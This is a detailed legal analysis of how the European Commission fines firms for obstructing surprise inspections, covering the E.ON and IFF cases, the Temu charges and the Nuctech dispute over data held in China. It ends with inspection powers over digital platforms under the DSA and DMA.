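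Daily penalties therefore put strong pressure on a firm that openly keeps inspectors out, but they don't help once a document has been shredded, because the firm can no longer produce it. For destroyed evidence, the Commission has only the single fine of up to 1%.

Neither article allows fines for resisting an inspection of a private home. If a director refuses to let the inspectors in, the Commission has to rely on the judge's authorisation and the police.

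The Commission must hear the firm before it imposes a fine. It must impose the fine within three years of the obstruction, although each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to six years in total. Time spent in court doesn't count. If the firm challenges the fine, the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Two broken seals

The first fine for a broken seal went to E.ON Energie, a German energy company. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012), inspectors searching its Munich offices in May 2006 could not finish in one day, so they locked the documents they had selected in a room and put a European Commission seal on the door. These seals are tear-proof plastic stickers that permanently show the word "VOID" if someone peels them off. The next morning, the inspectors found "VOID" showing on the seal.

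According to an account on the news site EUbusiness, E.ON first suggested that a cleaner had wiped the seal. Later it blamed vibrations, humidity, a cleaning product, the age of the seal and a dirty surface. It had also claimed that the Commission held the only key to the room, but 20 keys were in circulation. The Commission consulted the manufacturer and an independent expert, who could think of no explanation except that someone had removed the seal and put it back. Traces of glue beside the seal and on its back supported this conclusion.

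E.ON's argument about the seal's age deserved more attention than its argument about the cleaner, because the seal had apparently passed its recommended shelf life. The General Court answered that other seals from the same batch had shown no marks. E.ON objected that a fault in mass production may affect a single item, and that the other seals were on doors made of different materials. This was possible, but E.ON had no test to support it. The Court of Justice held that a firm cannot discredit a seal merely by suggesting that it might be defective, because otherwise the Commission could never rely on seals.

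Nobody proved that anyone had entered the room or taken a document. The inspectors had not yet listed the documents, so they could not tell whether any were missing. The General Court considered the lack of proof irrelevant, because a seal is meant to stop anyone from handling the papers while the inspectors are away. Requiring proof would have rewarded a firm for breaking the seal before the inspectors could make a list.

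On 30 January 2008 the Commission fined E.ON €38 million for a broken seal, an amount it put at 0.14% of the company's turnover. According to EUbusiness, the Commission did not set a higher fine because it had never fined a firm for breaking a seal before.

Advocate General Bot, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on E.ON's appeal, thought the General Court had accepted the amount of the fine too readily. The Commission's percentage implied a turnover of about €27 billion, but E.ON's annual report gave about €23 billion, and the company confirmed €25 billion at the hearing. Bot wanted the General Court to establish the correct figure and form its own view of the fine. He also thought it should have considered whether negligence justified a lower one.

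The Court of Justice did not follow Bot, and upheld the €38 million fine in November 2012. It would intervene only if the fine was so excessive as to be disproportionate. It noted that the Commission could have fined E.ON 10% of its turnover if it had proved an infringement of the competition rules. This comparison shows what E.ON could have gained by removing evidence, but it also measures the fine against an offence that the Commission had not proved. The Court did not answer Bot's questions about the turnover.

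In the second case, the Commission inspected French water companies in April 2010, including Lyonnaise des Eaux, a subsidiary of Suez Environnement. On the second morning, its officials found a broken seal at Lyonnaise des Eaux's headquarters. Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux admitted that an employee had broken it but said this was unintentional, according to Agence Europe's *Suez Environment and LDE are fined for breach of a seal* (2011). The Commission fined them €8 million in May 2011, taking into account that they had cooperated immediately and provided more information than required.

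### Diverted emails and deleted messages

Between the two seal cases, the Commission met resistance involving email rather than office doors. From 24 to 26 November 2009, it inspected two Czech energy companies in Prague, Energetický a průmyslový holding (EPH) and EP Investment Advisors. According to Mondaq's *EU General Court upholds European Commission's dawn raid powers*, the inspectors asked the companies to block the email accounts of four key people and set new passwords so that only the inspectors could open them.

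The inspectors then discovered that someone had changed the password for one account on the first day, which let the account's owner back in. An employee had also told the IT department to divert incoming emails away from some of the blocked accounts (The Register's *If the COMMISH says block that email account, BLOCK IT!* (2014)). The Commission regarded the access to the account as negligent and the diversion of emails as intentional. The fine totalled €2.5 million, according to CLMR's *European Commission fines Czech energy companies Energetický a průmyslový holding*.

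The companies argued that any failure was inadvertent and made no difference, but the court upheld the fine in November 2014 (Lipman, 2014, *EU Court Shows No Mercy For IT Dawn Raid Interference*). The decision under review had classified their behaviour as a refusal to submit to an inspection (General Court, 2014). A firm can therefore "refuse" an inspection even if it lets the inspectors in and gives them a room to work in.

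In March 2023, the Commission searched the offices of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American company, during the same wave of fragrance industry inspections that included Symrise. Inspectors asked to see some employees' phones, and on one they noticed that a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor after learning of the inspection. The messages contained business information.

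IFF admitted on the spot that an employee had deleted messages, and it helped restore them the same day. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) explains that this did not undo the infringement, because the firm had already produced incomplete records. The Commission also held it against IFF that the employee was senior, was one of the people it was investigating and had acted deliberately, and that nobody had told the inspectors about the deletion before they found it.

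The Commission considered a fine of 0.3% of IFF's turnover appropriate and then halved it. IFF had accepted liability and a maximum fine under a cooperation procedure modelled on cartel settlements. The Commission had never used this procedure for obstruction before. The final fine, announced in June 2024, was €15.9 million (European Commission's *Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages* (2024)). IFF said that a former employee had acted against its policy and legal guidance (CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *IFF fined €15.9m by the EC for “obstructing” antitrust raid* (2024)).

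A 50% reduction is generous for a firm that confessed only after inspectors had caught its employee. But the inspectors needed the messages more than the EU needed another €15.9 million. A firm that expects no reward for helping may leave the Commission's technicians to recover messages on their own, and they might fail.

The table compares the four fines with the legal maximum, calculated from the percentages that the Commission gives.

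| Firm | Year of the fine | Fine | Share of turnover | Approximate maximum at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON Energie | 2008 | €38 million | 0.14% | €271 million |
| Suez and Lyonnaise des Eaux | 2011 | €8 million | 0.065% | €123 million |
| EPH and EP Investment Advisors | 2012 | €2.5 million | 0.25% | €10 million |
| IFF | 2024 | €15.9 million | 0.15% | €106 million |

If E.ON's turnover was €25 billion, as the company said, its maximum fine would have been €250 million. No fine was more than about a quarter of the maximum the Commission could have imposed. The smallest fine, on the Czech companies, was the largest in proportion to turnover.

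### The charges against Temu

In the latest case, the Commission carried out a surprise inspection in Dublin from 2 to 5 December 2025 at WhaleCo, the subsidiary through which the Chinese group PDD Holdings runs the online shop Temu in the EU. It acted under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which targets subsidies from non-EU governments that distort competition in the EU. Officials from the Irish competition authority assisted with the inspection but took no part in the investigation afterwards, according to Irish Legal News' *Temu accused of obstructing EU foreign subsides inspection in Dublin* (2026). The alleged obstruction involved no broken seal or deleted message.

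On 31 July 2026 the Commission sent the companies a Statement of Grounds, a document that sets out its objections before it decides on a fine. The European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Grounds to Temu over possible obstruction of inspection* alleges that Temu failed to comply with several basic requests. The inspectors had asked for three things:

- how Temu organises and manages its EU activities
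- which IT tools and systems it uses for them
- specific books and records about them

The Commission says inspectors usually make such requests early in an inspection, and that without the answers it could not examine sources that might have been relevant. These findings are preliminary, and Temu can consult the Commission's file and reply. Any fine cannot exceed 1% of turnover, the same ceiling as under Regulation 1/2003.

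Temu (2026) rejected the findings the next day, saying it had cooperated fully and complied with every request during the inspection. It also denied receiving any foreign subsidies that distort the EU market. Landauro reported the charges and the denial for Reuters in *Temu hit with EU charges for not cooperating in December raid*.

The two accounts contradict each other, and the case will probably depend on the details. A removed seal shows the word "VOID", and a deleted message often leaves traces on the phone. Withholding information is harder to prove, because the firm may say that it misunderstood the question, that the right person was away or that the records did not exist. The Commission will need a precise record of what its inspectors asked for, when they asked and what they received. Its dispute with Nuctech, another Chinese company, was clearer because Nuctech refused to hand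 over mailboxes.

If the charges are upheld, they will show how much help a firm must give inspectors to avoid breaching its duty to cooperate. A vague answer about IT systems on the first morning of a digital inspection may keep more evidence from inspectors than deleting a chat would.

### Do the fines deter a firm with much to hide?

The Commission says that fines for tampering with records should be high enough to deter firms from tampering to avoid a larger fine for the infringement itself. The caps alone cannot ensure this, because the maximum fine for the infringement is ten times the maximum for obstruction. Advocate General Bot used the Commission's figures to put E.ON's maximum fine for an infringement at €2.7 billion.

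A firm can gain by destroying evidence even if it is certain to be caught. Suppose that the firm with €50 billion in turnover expects a cartel fine of €1 billion if the Commission finds certain messages. An obstruction fine at IFF's final rate of 0.15% would cost it €75 million, so deleting the messages would save it money on average if that lowered the risk of the cartel fine by more than 7.5 percentage points. At the full 1%, the obstruction fine would be €500 million, and the deletion would have to lower the risk by more than 50 points. But if the firm expected the maximum cartel fine of €5 billion, a reduction of more than 10 points would be enough even at the 1% rate.

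In this example the maximum fine would deter most firms from deleting messages, but the Commission has never imposed a fine close to it. It may have had good reasons, since E.ON's case was the first of its kind, Suez cooperated, and IFF helped to recover the data. But a manager who compares the published fines with the cost of a cartel decision will find the risk of deleting messages quite small.

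The calculation leaves out the chance that the deletion fails. The IFF employee gained nothing, because the inspectors recovered the messages. If staff believe that inspectors usually recover deleted messages, the Commission's forensic software probably deters them more than its fines do. It is hard to know how often inspectors succeed, since a deletion that nobody notices never leads to a case. After a seal was broken at E.ON, the Commission never found out whether it had lost any evidence.

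The Commission can also punish obstruction by increasing the final fine for the infringement, which may already be large. Its questions and answers on IFF name three older cartel cases in which it treated obstruction as an aggravating circumstance, concerning industrial bags, bitumen and professional videotapes. According to EUbusiness, earlier increases of this kind amounted to several million euros.

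However, the total still cannot exceed 10% of turnover, so an increase does not deter a firm that already faces the maximum. The Commission can also increase a fine only if it proves the infringement. If the firm shredded the only good evidence, there will be no fine to increase. A separate fine for obstruction avoids this problem, since E.ON had to pay whether or not the Commission could prove anything else.

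A stronger response would be an adverse inference, in which the authority assumes that missing evidence would have harmed the firm that destroyed it. Firms would have much less incentive to destroy evidence, because deleting a message would no longer make the accusation harder to prove. The provisions on inspections and penalties in Regulation 1/2003 contain no such rule. In the E.ON case, the courts did expect the company to disprove the breach of a seal once the Commission had good evidence of it, but this did not make E.ON guilty of a cartel.

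There are good reasons to be careful about inferring a cartel from deleted messages. An employee may delete messages because they reveal an affair or a job application, and the firm shouldn't be punished for a cartel on that basis. The inference is more reasonable if other evidence already points to an agreement and the missing messages were exchanged with a competitor named in it, since the deletion could then support the case without having to prove it.

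The Commission can fine only firms, so larger fines and adverse inferences would not penalise the employee who deletes messages. A manager who fears dismissal, or prosecution under national law, may want to delete them even if the company would rather hand them over. The company is then fined for a deletion it tried to prevent, as IFF says it did.

Negligence is enough for a fine, so companies cannot excuse themselves by blaming a careless employee, and they have a reason to control their staff more closely. E.ON had its own security service but, according to EUbusiness, had not told everyone in the building to leave the inspectors' seal alone.

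## Firms and evidence outside the European Union

Firms can also refuse to give inspectors evidence that is held outside the European Union. In April 2024, European Commission officials visited the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' mailboxes. Nuctech answered that the emails were on its parent company's servers in China and that Chinese law restricted their export. The main case is still before the EU courts. In May 2026, the Chinese government forbade anyone to help the Commission with such requests.

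Lawyers often discuss such cases under the single heading of "extraterritorial" powers, but they involve three questions with different answers.

| Question | Answer | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| Does EU law apply to what a foreign firm does abroad? | Yes, if the firm puts its plan into practice in the EU, or if its conduct has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects there | The *Intel* judgments of 2014 and 2017 |
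| May inspectors enter premises abroad? | Only if the other country cooperates | Article 15 of the Foreign Subsidies Regulation |
| May inspectors demand data stored abroad through an office in the EU? | Probably yes if the office can open the data; unsettled if it cannot | Article 14 of the Foreign Subsidies Regulation and an interim order of August 2024 |

### Conduct and premises abroad

The Commission can fine manufacturers that agree on prices in Seoul and charge them in Hamburg, because EU competition law applies regardless of where they made the agreement. In *Intel*, a case about the American chipmaker, the General Court held in 2014 that the law applies if a firm implements a practice in the EU or if the practice has the required effects there. The Court of Justice explained in 2017 that if the rules covered only agreements made in the EU, firms could evade them simply by making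 their agreements elsewhere.

The power to fine the manufacturers does not include a power to search their offices in Seoul. Under international law, officials may not normally search premises in another country without its permission. Regulation 1/2003 has no article on inspections outside the EU. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation, under which the Commission also inspected Temu, allows them in Article 15. Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies* points out that they require the cooperation of the country concerned.

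A surprise visit outside the European Union is difficult because the Commission has to tell the foreign government first. In Nuctech's case, it would also have little hope of getting permission. The European Commission's *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation in case FS.100068* traces Nuctech's ownership through its parent, Tsinghua Tongfang, and the China National Nuclear Corporation to the Chinese government. The Commission suspects Chinese authorities of giving Nuctech unfair subsidies, and it would need the Chinese government's permission to search for evidence of them.

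The Commission can, however, order a foreign group to submit to an inspection and then visit the group's offices in the EU. It addressed the Nuctech decision of 16 April 2024 to Tsinghua Tongfang and all the companies it controls, but its inspectors went only to Poland and the Netherlands. The General Court said in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024) that the courts had often approved this practice under Regulation 1/2003.

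### Where data is stored and who can open it

Article 14 of the Foreign Subsidies Regulation gives inspectors much the same powers as Regulation 1/2003. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) notes that inspectors may also have access to any information that is accessible to the entity under inspection. Regulation 1/2003 does not contain these words.

The wording matters because an email can be stored in one country and read in another. Suppose a sales manager in Warsaw opens a message stored on a server in Beijing. Inspectors in Warsaw can ask for the message if access from Poland is enough, but not if the message must be stored there.

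The inspection at Nuctech lasted from 23 to 26 April 2024. The mailboxes that Nuctech said were in China belonged to employees with Chinese citizenship, and the Commission asked the company to preserve those mailboxes. On 8 May it repeated its request and told the company to provide the data by the start of the continued inspection in Brussels.

The Polish and Dutch subsidiaries sued on 29 May, the day before the continued inspection began. They asked the General Court to annul the inspection decision and the later requests, and to suspend them until it ruled.

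### Two judges refuse to suspend the inspection

The President of the General Court refused the suspension on 12 August 2024. He found neither a plausible case nor a risk of serious and irreparable harm. He also considered the Commission's interests more important than Nuctech's. His order answered the company's main arguments as follows:

- **Jurisdiction.** If EU law applies to a firm's conduct abroad, the Commission must be able to ask the firm for information about that conduct. Otherwise companies would have an incentive to store their data outside the EU to obstruct investigations.
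- **Access.** The subsidiaries had not explained why they could not reach the mailboxes. They did not claim, for example, that laptops connected to the Chinese servers were unable to open them.
- **Chinese law.** Nuctech cited Chinese laws on data security, personal information and state secrets. A breach of the state secrets law could lead to up to seven years in prison. But these laws prohibited disclosure only without official permission, and Nuctech had not shown that it had asked for permission or that the mailboxes contained state secrets.
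- **Doing business in the EU.** A company that chooses to operate in the EU cannot, in principle, use another country's rules to avoid EU law. It may store its data where it likes, but it cannot rely on that choice to withhold mailboxes that its staff use for their daily work in the EU.

The President's answer on access was convincing, because Nuctech knew how its own systems worked and had provided no evidence. His answer on jurisdiction is more doubtful. International law gives states more freedom to apply their laws to events abroad than to collect evidence there, and the President moved quickly from one to the other. Batchelor, Junck and colleagues (2024), in *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies*, consider the order open to challenge for this reason. The same reasoning would let Chinese officials in Shanghai demand that a German company's local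 office give them access to mailboxes held in Munich.

The Commission can reply that it sent nobody to China. It asked companies in Warsaw and Rotterdam for access to accounts that their employees used in those cities, which is much less intrusive for China than a search in Beijing. This reply works only if the two companies could provide that access.

Nuctech appealed, and on 21 March 2025 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice also refused to suspend the inspection. According to Wolters Kluwer, the appeal failed because Nuctech had not shown a risk of serious and irreparable harm. Money can normally compensate for fines, and the company had not provided enough evidence that it risked losing its licences or facing criminal penalties. The Vice-President therefore did not need to decide whether the first order was right about data in China.

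Neither order is a final ruling on the Commission's powers. The President of the General Court said that he was not prejudging the main case, and the Vice-President did not address the issue.

Meanwhile, the Commission held a second continued inspection from 3 to 9 April 2025 and opened an in-depth investigation on 11 December. It said it had sufficient indications that Nuctech had received grants, tax advantages and cheap loans that distorted competition in the EU. The Commission did not mention in its notice whether it had obtained the mailboxes.

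### The hearing of 14 April 2026

An enlarged panel of the General Court heard the main case almost two years after the inspection. By then the dispute centred on 21 mailboxes. VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), a note by the law firm that represents Nuctech, describes them as archived on the company's servers in China before any suspicion arose.

If that is correct, Nuctech did not move the emails to hide them from this investigation. Archiving may also make the emails harder to open from an employee's laptop.

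Crofts (2026) reports in *Nuctech’s IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* that Nuctech argued the Commission was interfering with companies' freedom to organise their IT systems. The Commission's lawyers answered that companies active in the European market must follow its rules and not hinder the policing of foreign subsidies.

The judges also have to decide what "the entity subject to the inspection" means. If it means only the subsidiary that the inspectors visit, then its passwords and network connections matter. If it means the whole group to which the Commission addressed its decision, the Chinese parent can open its own servers, and the word "accessible" hardly limits the Commission. Nuctech objects to the wider reading. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-284/24* (2024), Nuctech's first argument in the main case is that the Commission may not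 demand information from a Nuctech company outside the EU under threat of penalties.

The General Court could still avoid the issue. It normally judges an inspection decision by the facts when the decision was adopted, as it did in *Red Bull*, and the inspectors asked for the mailboxes only afterwards. Crofts reports that the judges explored whether Nuctech could challenge the follow-up decisions on the mailboxes. They could also annul the inspection decision on Nuctech's separate claim that the Commission had too little evidence to order an inspection.

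The General Court had not ruled by 15 June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons, and appears not to have ruled since. The firm expects the final outcome to influence similar powers in other fields, including competition, consumer protection and possibly artificial intelligence.

### China forbids cooperation

On 15 May 2026, a month after the hearing, China's Ministry of Justice designated the Commission's cross-border measures in the Nuctech case as unjustified extraterritorial jurisdiction. This was the first use of a regulation that China's government adopted in April (Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues, 2026, *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified”*).

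The announcement is a blocking order, which forbids people to comply with a foreign authority's demand. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* translates it as saying that "no organization or individual may implement or assist in implementing" the measures. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said that the Commission had breached international law by demanding broad and unnecessary information located in China. It also complained that the EU had compelled Chinese banks to cooperate.

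The order covers only the EU's measures against Chinese entities. Squire Patton Boggs therefore thinks that Nuctech's European subsidiaries may still hand over their own data, but not data belonging to the Chinese parent or to other Chinese companies. The 21 mailboxes are hard to classify under this reading because the Commission regards them as accounts for work in Europe, while Nuctech's lawyers emphasise that they are stored on servers in China.

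The order applies to everyone, in any country. Banks with records of Nuctech's loans, lawyers who review its documents and IT companies that transfer its data could all break it. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expects the order to mainly affect these third parties, because the Commission is unlikely to back down but needs their help. The Commission has described its requests as "standard measures".

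China has several ways to enforce the ban. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* explains that the Ministry of Justice can issue a separate prohibition order to a particular company or person, and violators may face fines, trade restrictions, limits on data transfers or travel bans. China may also put foreign companies that help carry out the EU's measures on a "Malicious Entity List", and could then freeze their assets or ban them from trading with Chinese partners. Chinese companies can also sue for compensation.

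On 19 August 2026, the ministry announced a second designation under the decree, concerning the EU's investigation of the online retailer JD.com. It came about three months after the first, which makes the first hard to dismiss as a one-off. When CMS described the second designation, China had not publicly used either the individual orders or the list against anyone.

### The choice Nuctech faces

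If Nuctech's subsidiaries withhold the mailboxes, the Commission can impose fines and daily penalties up to the same ceilings as under Regulation 1/2003. It can also decide the subsidy case on "the facts available" under Article 16 of the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which may leave the company worse off. If the subsidiaries hand the mailboxes over, they and their parent risk Chinese penalties.

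Nuctech may worry more about the decision on available facts than about the fine. Geopolitechs describes an EU investigation in 2010 and 2011 into Chinese subsidies for coated paper. Banks did not hand over their complete loan files because of Chinese confidentiality rules. The Commission used much higher interest rates from outside China for comparison, concluded that the companies had received large subsidies, and won in court.

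Under Chinese law, a company can ask the Ministry of Justice for an exemption, but nobody outside the ministry knows how it will treat such requests. Even a refusal could help Nuctech, because the President of the General Court criticised it for not showing that it had asked for permission.

Lawyers disagree about whether the blocking order will help Nuctech in the EU courts. Mei thinks it will not, since EU law does not excuse a company merely because another state has forbidden it to comply (*China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, 2026). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs thinks it at least arguable that a specific prohibition deserves more weight than the general Chinese laws Nuctech cited in 2024.

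The order gives Nuctech better evidence of a real conflict between the two legal systems, but it does not refute the President's point that companies choosing to do business in the EU accept its rules. European judges also have reason to be cautious, because the Chinese state ultimately owns Nuctech. If they accepted the order as a complete defence, a government could protect a company it owns from an investigation by publishing an announcement.

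The order also came too late to make the April 2024 inspection decision unlawful, if the General Court judges that decision by the facts at the time. The order may matter more if the Commission tries to fine Nuctech for withholding the mailboxes, because a court could then consider whether the company had any lawful way to provide them.

### How British courts answered the same question

Two British judgments show how much an authority's power to demand documents from abroad can depend on the law it uses. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its domestic powers to make KBR, an American company, produce documents held abroad. Batchelor and colleagues explain that the court presumed Parliament intended the law to apply only within the UK. The Serious Fraud Office had to ask the other country for help under international treaties.

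In 2023 the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in a competition case, allowing the Competition and Markets Authority to demand documents from the German parent companies of Volkswagen and BMW. The judges found that the Competition Act 1998 was implicitly meant to apply abroad, and that a narrower reading would give conspirators "a perverse incentive" to organise cartels against the UK from other countries.

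The Court of Appeal's concern about evasion resembles the reasoning in Nuctech's case. But the British authority openly addressed its demand to companies abroad, so the court did not need to ask which documents a local office could open on its computers. Addressing the foreign company is more straightforward than treating a document in China as accessible in Warsaw. Enforcement remains a problem, because a foreign company with few assets in the United Kingdom may ignore the demand.

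British judges have also been sceptical of foreign blocking laws. In 2024 the High Court ordered car makers to disclose documents despite a French law against it, because it saw no real risk that France would prosecute them. The same test could lead to a different result for China, whose government has publicly named the Nuctech investigation and threatened countermeasures.

### Can a group lock out its own office?

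If the Commission's power depends on access, a company has a reason to make sure that its European staff cannot open data held elsewhere. Batchelor and colleagues advise companies to consider separating their systems in this way. A group could do it as follows:

1. It lists its data by type, location and the people who can open it.
2. It keeps head-office files on separate systems and gives European accounts access only to what those employees need for their work.
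3. It places the administrators of those systems outside the EU, so that nobody in the European office can grant wider access.
4. It records the business or legal reasons for these limits before any investigation begins, along with any foreign laws that restrict the export of data.

Such limits may be legitimate, because many privacy laws already require companies to restrict access. They would also make it harder for the Commission to obtain data. According to Batchelor and colleagues, in competition inspections it claims only data that the local subsidiary can open in the ordinary course of business. The Nuctech order did not settle whether a subsidiary must ask its parent for other data.

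Keeping data out of a European office's reach works better for some data than for others. A Chinese parent can keep its board minutes and loan contracts from its Dutch office, but an employee in Rotterdam needs access to the mailbox they use every day. The President of the General Court relied on this kind of daily use when he rejected Nuctech's argument about storage. His reasoning applies less clearly to an archive that only head office can open.

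The Commission can also send the parent a written request for information, but that gives the parent time to remove evidence. The Commission's idea of letting inspectors under Regulation 1/2003 examine records wherever they are stored would not fully solve the problem either, because inspectors would still need someone who can open the system. A group that wants to separate its systems has to do so before an inspection, because if it cut off the Rotterdam office after the inspectors arrived, the Commission could treat that as obstruction.

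## On-site inspection of digital platforms

If the Commission obtains Nuctech's mailboxes, its inspectors can read them. Evidence about an online platform can be harder to interpret, because the platform may break the law through software that decides which posts or products people see, and there may be no written record of how that software behaves. Two EU laws from 2022 adapt the model of competition inspections to online platforms.

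The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services deal with illegal content and other harms. Under the DSA, the Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restrains "gatekeepers", large platforms that connect businesses with their customers. The first six gatekeepers the Commission designated were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft (Kuipers, King and colleagues, 2024, *What to expect during dawn raids under the DMA, the DSA*).

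### The inspection powers side by side

Article 69 of the DSA (Council of the EU text) and Article 23 of the DMA (EUR-Lex text) repeat the five powers in Regulation 1/2003 and add to them. The additions are in bold.

| Power | Regulation 1/2003 | DSA, Article 69 | DMA, Article 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter premises, land and vehicles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examine records on any medium | If they relate to the business | If they relate to the online service concerned | If they relate to the business |
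| Copy records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seal premises and records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question staff | About facts or documents on the subject of the inspection | The same, **and other questions on that subject** | The same, **and a separate general power to put questions** |
| Demand access to, and explanations of, the firm's organisation, IT systems, algorithms, data handling and business practices | Not listed | **Yes** | **Yes** |
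| Use auditors or experts whom the Commission appoints | Not listed | **Yes** | **Yes** |

An algorithm here means the set of calculations that software uses to choose the next video or order search results. Kuipers and colleagues point out that EU law had never before explicitly given the Commission access to algorithms. The practical change may be smaller than this suggests, because source code on a company's server was arguably already a business record that inspectors could copy, and they could already ask staff about facts. But code alone rarely reveals what a platform does, because the result also depends on data and settings. The new power also removes an argument that firms could have made before, that they had to explain only particular facts or documents and not a whole system.

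Suppose the Commission suspects a gatekeeper of ranking its own products above those of its rivals. Its inspectors could use the powers in this order:

1. They ask who is responsible for the ranking and where that team keeps its code and test results.
2. They have an engineer open the ranking system and explain what moves a product up or down.
3. They ask what data the system uses and whether it treats the firm's own products differently.
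4. They compare the engineer's answers with the team's messages and test records, which they can examine and copy under the older powers.

Most of these questions concern facts, so under *Orkem* the firm would probably have to answer them. It could still refuse to admit that it had meant to harm its rivals. According to Kuipers and colleagues, the competition rules on a firm's right to defend itself, outside lawyers and legal professional privilege still apply under the new laws.

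The laws provide for outside experts because few officials can tell whether an engineer's explanation is complete. Under the DMA, these experts may demand access and explanations and question any employee. The matching paragraph of the DSA mentions explanations but not access, and provides only for questions to "key personnel". Kuipers and colleagues note that neither law defines the experts' role precisely or sets a minimum standard of expertise or independence, although the Commission must rotate the people it appoints. This is a serious gap because many people who understand a large platform's systems have probably worked for the platform or a competitor. The DMA at least binds the experts to professional secrecy.

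### Smaller differences from competition inspections

Most of the remaining rules follow Regulation 1/2003, including the choice between a written authorisation and a binding decision and the limits on what a national judge may review. Neither law requires the Commission to warn the firm. A few differences could matter in a dispute:

- **Other businesses.** The DSA expressly allows inspections of any business that may reasonably know about the suspected infringement, including the firms that audit platforms.
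- **Private homes.** Neither law has an equivalent of Article 21 of Regulation 1/2003, so the Commission cannot use them to search a director's house.
- **Broken seals.** The DMA lets inspectors seal rooms and records, but its list of fines doesn't mention breaking a seal. The Commission would have to treat the breach as a refusal to submit to the inspection, as it did with the diverted emails at the Czech energy companies.
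- **Fines.** Resisting an inspection can cost up to 1% of worldwide turnover under either law. The maximum for the infringement itself is 6% under the DSA and 10% under the DMA, or 20% for a repeated infringement. A platform therefore has less to gain from destroying evidence in a DSA case than in a cartel case, but a repeat offender under the DMA may have more.

The DSA's paragraph on written authorisations also seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it requires inspectors to show an authorisation only where the firm has produced incomplete records or given misleading answers. The DMA's version makes more sense, because it requires the authorisation to warn the firm that it can be fined for doing either.

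Neither article specifies how much suspicion the Commission needs. Kuipers and colleagues consider it an open question how authorities will approach this. The EU courts will probably require sufficiently serious indicia, as they do under Regulation 1/2003. That regulation also refers only to "necessary" inspections, and the courts developed the requirement themselves. Both new laws also let the national judge ask why the Commission suspects an infringement, which would be pointless if the Commission needed no grounds.

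Under the DSA, each member state appoints a Digital Services Coordinator, which can inspect online services within its jurisdiction or ask a court to order an inspection. It can also seize information, a power the DSA does not list for the Commission.

### Access without a visit

Article 72 of the DSA lets the Commission monitor the largest platforms from a distance. The Commission can order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. It can also require the platform to keep documents, and it can appoint independent experts to help with the monitoring. The article doesn't require the Commission to suspect an infringement, which makes this power closer to routine supervision than to a cartel investigation.

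Article 26 of the DMA is narrower, covering orders to keep documents and the appointment of experts. Article 21, on requests for information, instead allows the Commission to demand "any data and algorithms" from a gatekeeper, along with information about testing, such as the results of a trial in which some users saw a different version of a page. If the Commission makes the demand by decision, it can fine the gatekeeper as much for withholding access as for refusing an inspection.

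The best tool depends mainly on what the Commission wants to know and whether the firm could hide it after a warning.

| What the Commission needs | Likely choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Figures, policies or reports that the firm already has | Request for information | The firm does the collecting and risks a fine for false answers |
| How a ranking system behaves over several months | Access to data and algorithms, with experts | The software changes, and testing it takes time |
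| Records that the firm may soon delete as a matter of routine | Order to keep documents | The Commission can secure them before it decides what it needs |
| Messages or studies that someone may want to conceal | Surprise inspection | A letter would give people time to remove them |
| Immediate answers from a particular employee | Surprise inspection | Interviews under both laws require the person's consent |

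### The record up to October 2026

No on-site inspection under either act appears to have become public by October 2026. The Commission often discloses its competition inspections. For example, The Brussels Times' *EU investigates chocolate firm over claims of market segmentation practices* reported a visit to a chocolate company in two member states. The lack of any such disclosure about platforms is therefore some evidence that no inspection has taken place, though an undisclosed visit remains possible. The Commission inspected Temu's Dublin office under a different law, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation (Avcioglu, 2026, *European Commission accuses Temu of obstructing foreign subsidies inspection*).

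Under the DSA, the Commission has relied mostly on written requests for information. From October 2023 it sent them to X, Facebook, Instagram, AliExpress, TikTok and YouTube, among others, and the answers led it to open several proceedings.

Two completed cases show what it can prove this way. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for underestimating the risk that shoppers would come across illegal products. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the main evidence:

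- Temu's own risk assessments from 2024 and 2025
- its replies to two formal requests for information
- information from third parties
- data from customs and market surveillance authorities
- products that an independent testing organisation bought on the site for the Commission

A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the tested baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission could compare these results with the risk assessment that Temu already had to write. Internal messages might have shown whether Temu's managers knew that the assessment was wrong, but the Commission didn't have to prove that they knew, because negligence is enough for a fine.

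The other case concerned X, which the Commission fined €120 million. The decision became public only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how the Commission combined X's replies with independent studies, interviews with experts and its own tests. Officials who tested X's archive of advertisements found that every report, even an empty one, took three minutes and 20 seconds to arrive, because the search tool made the user's browser check for an update 100 times, at two seconds each. A French research institute also found that the archive contained only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of users.

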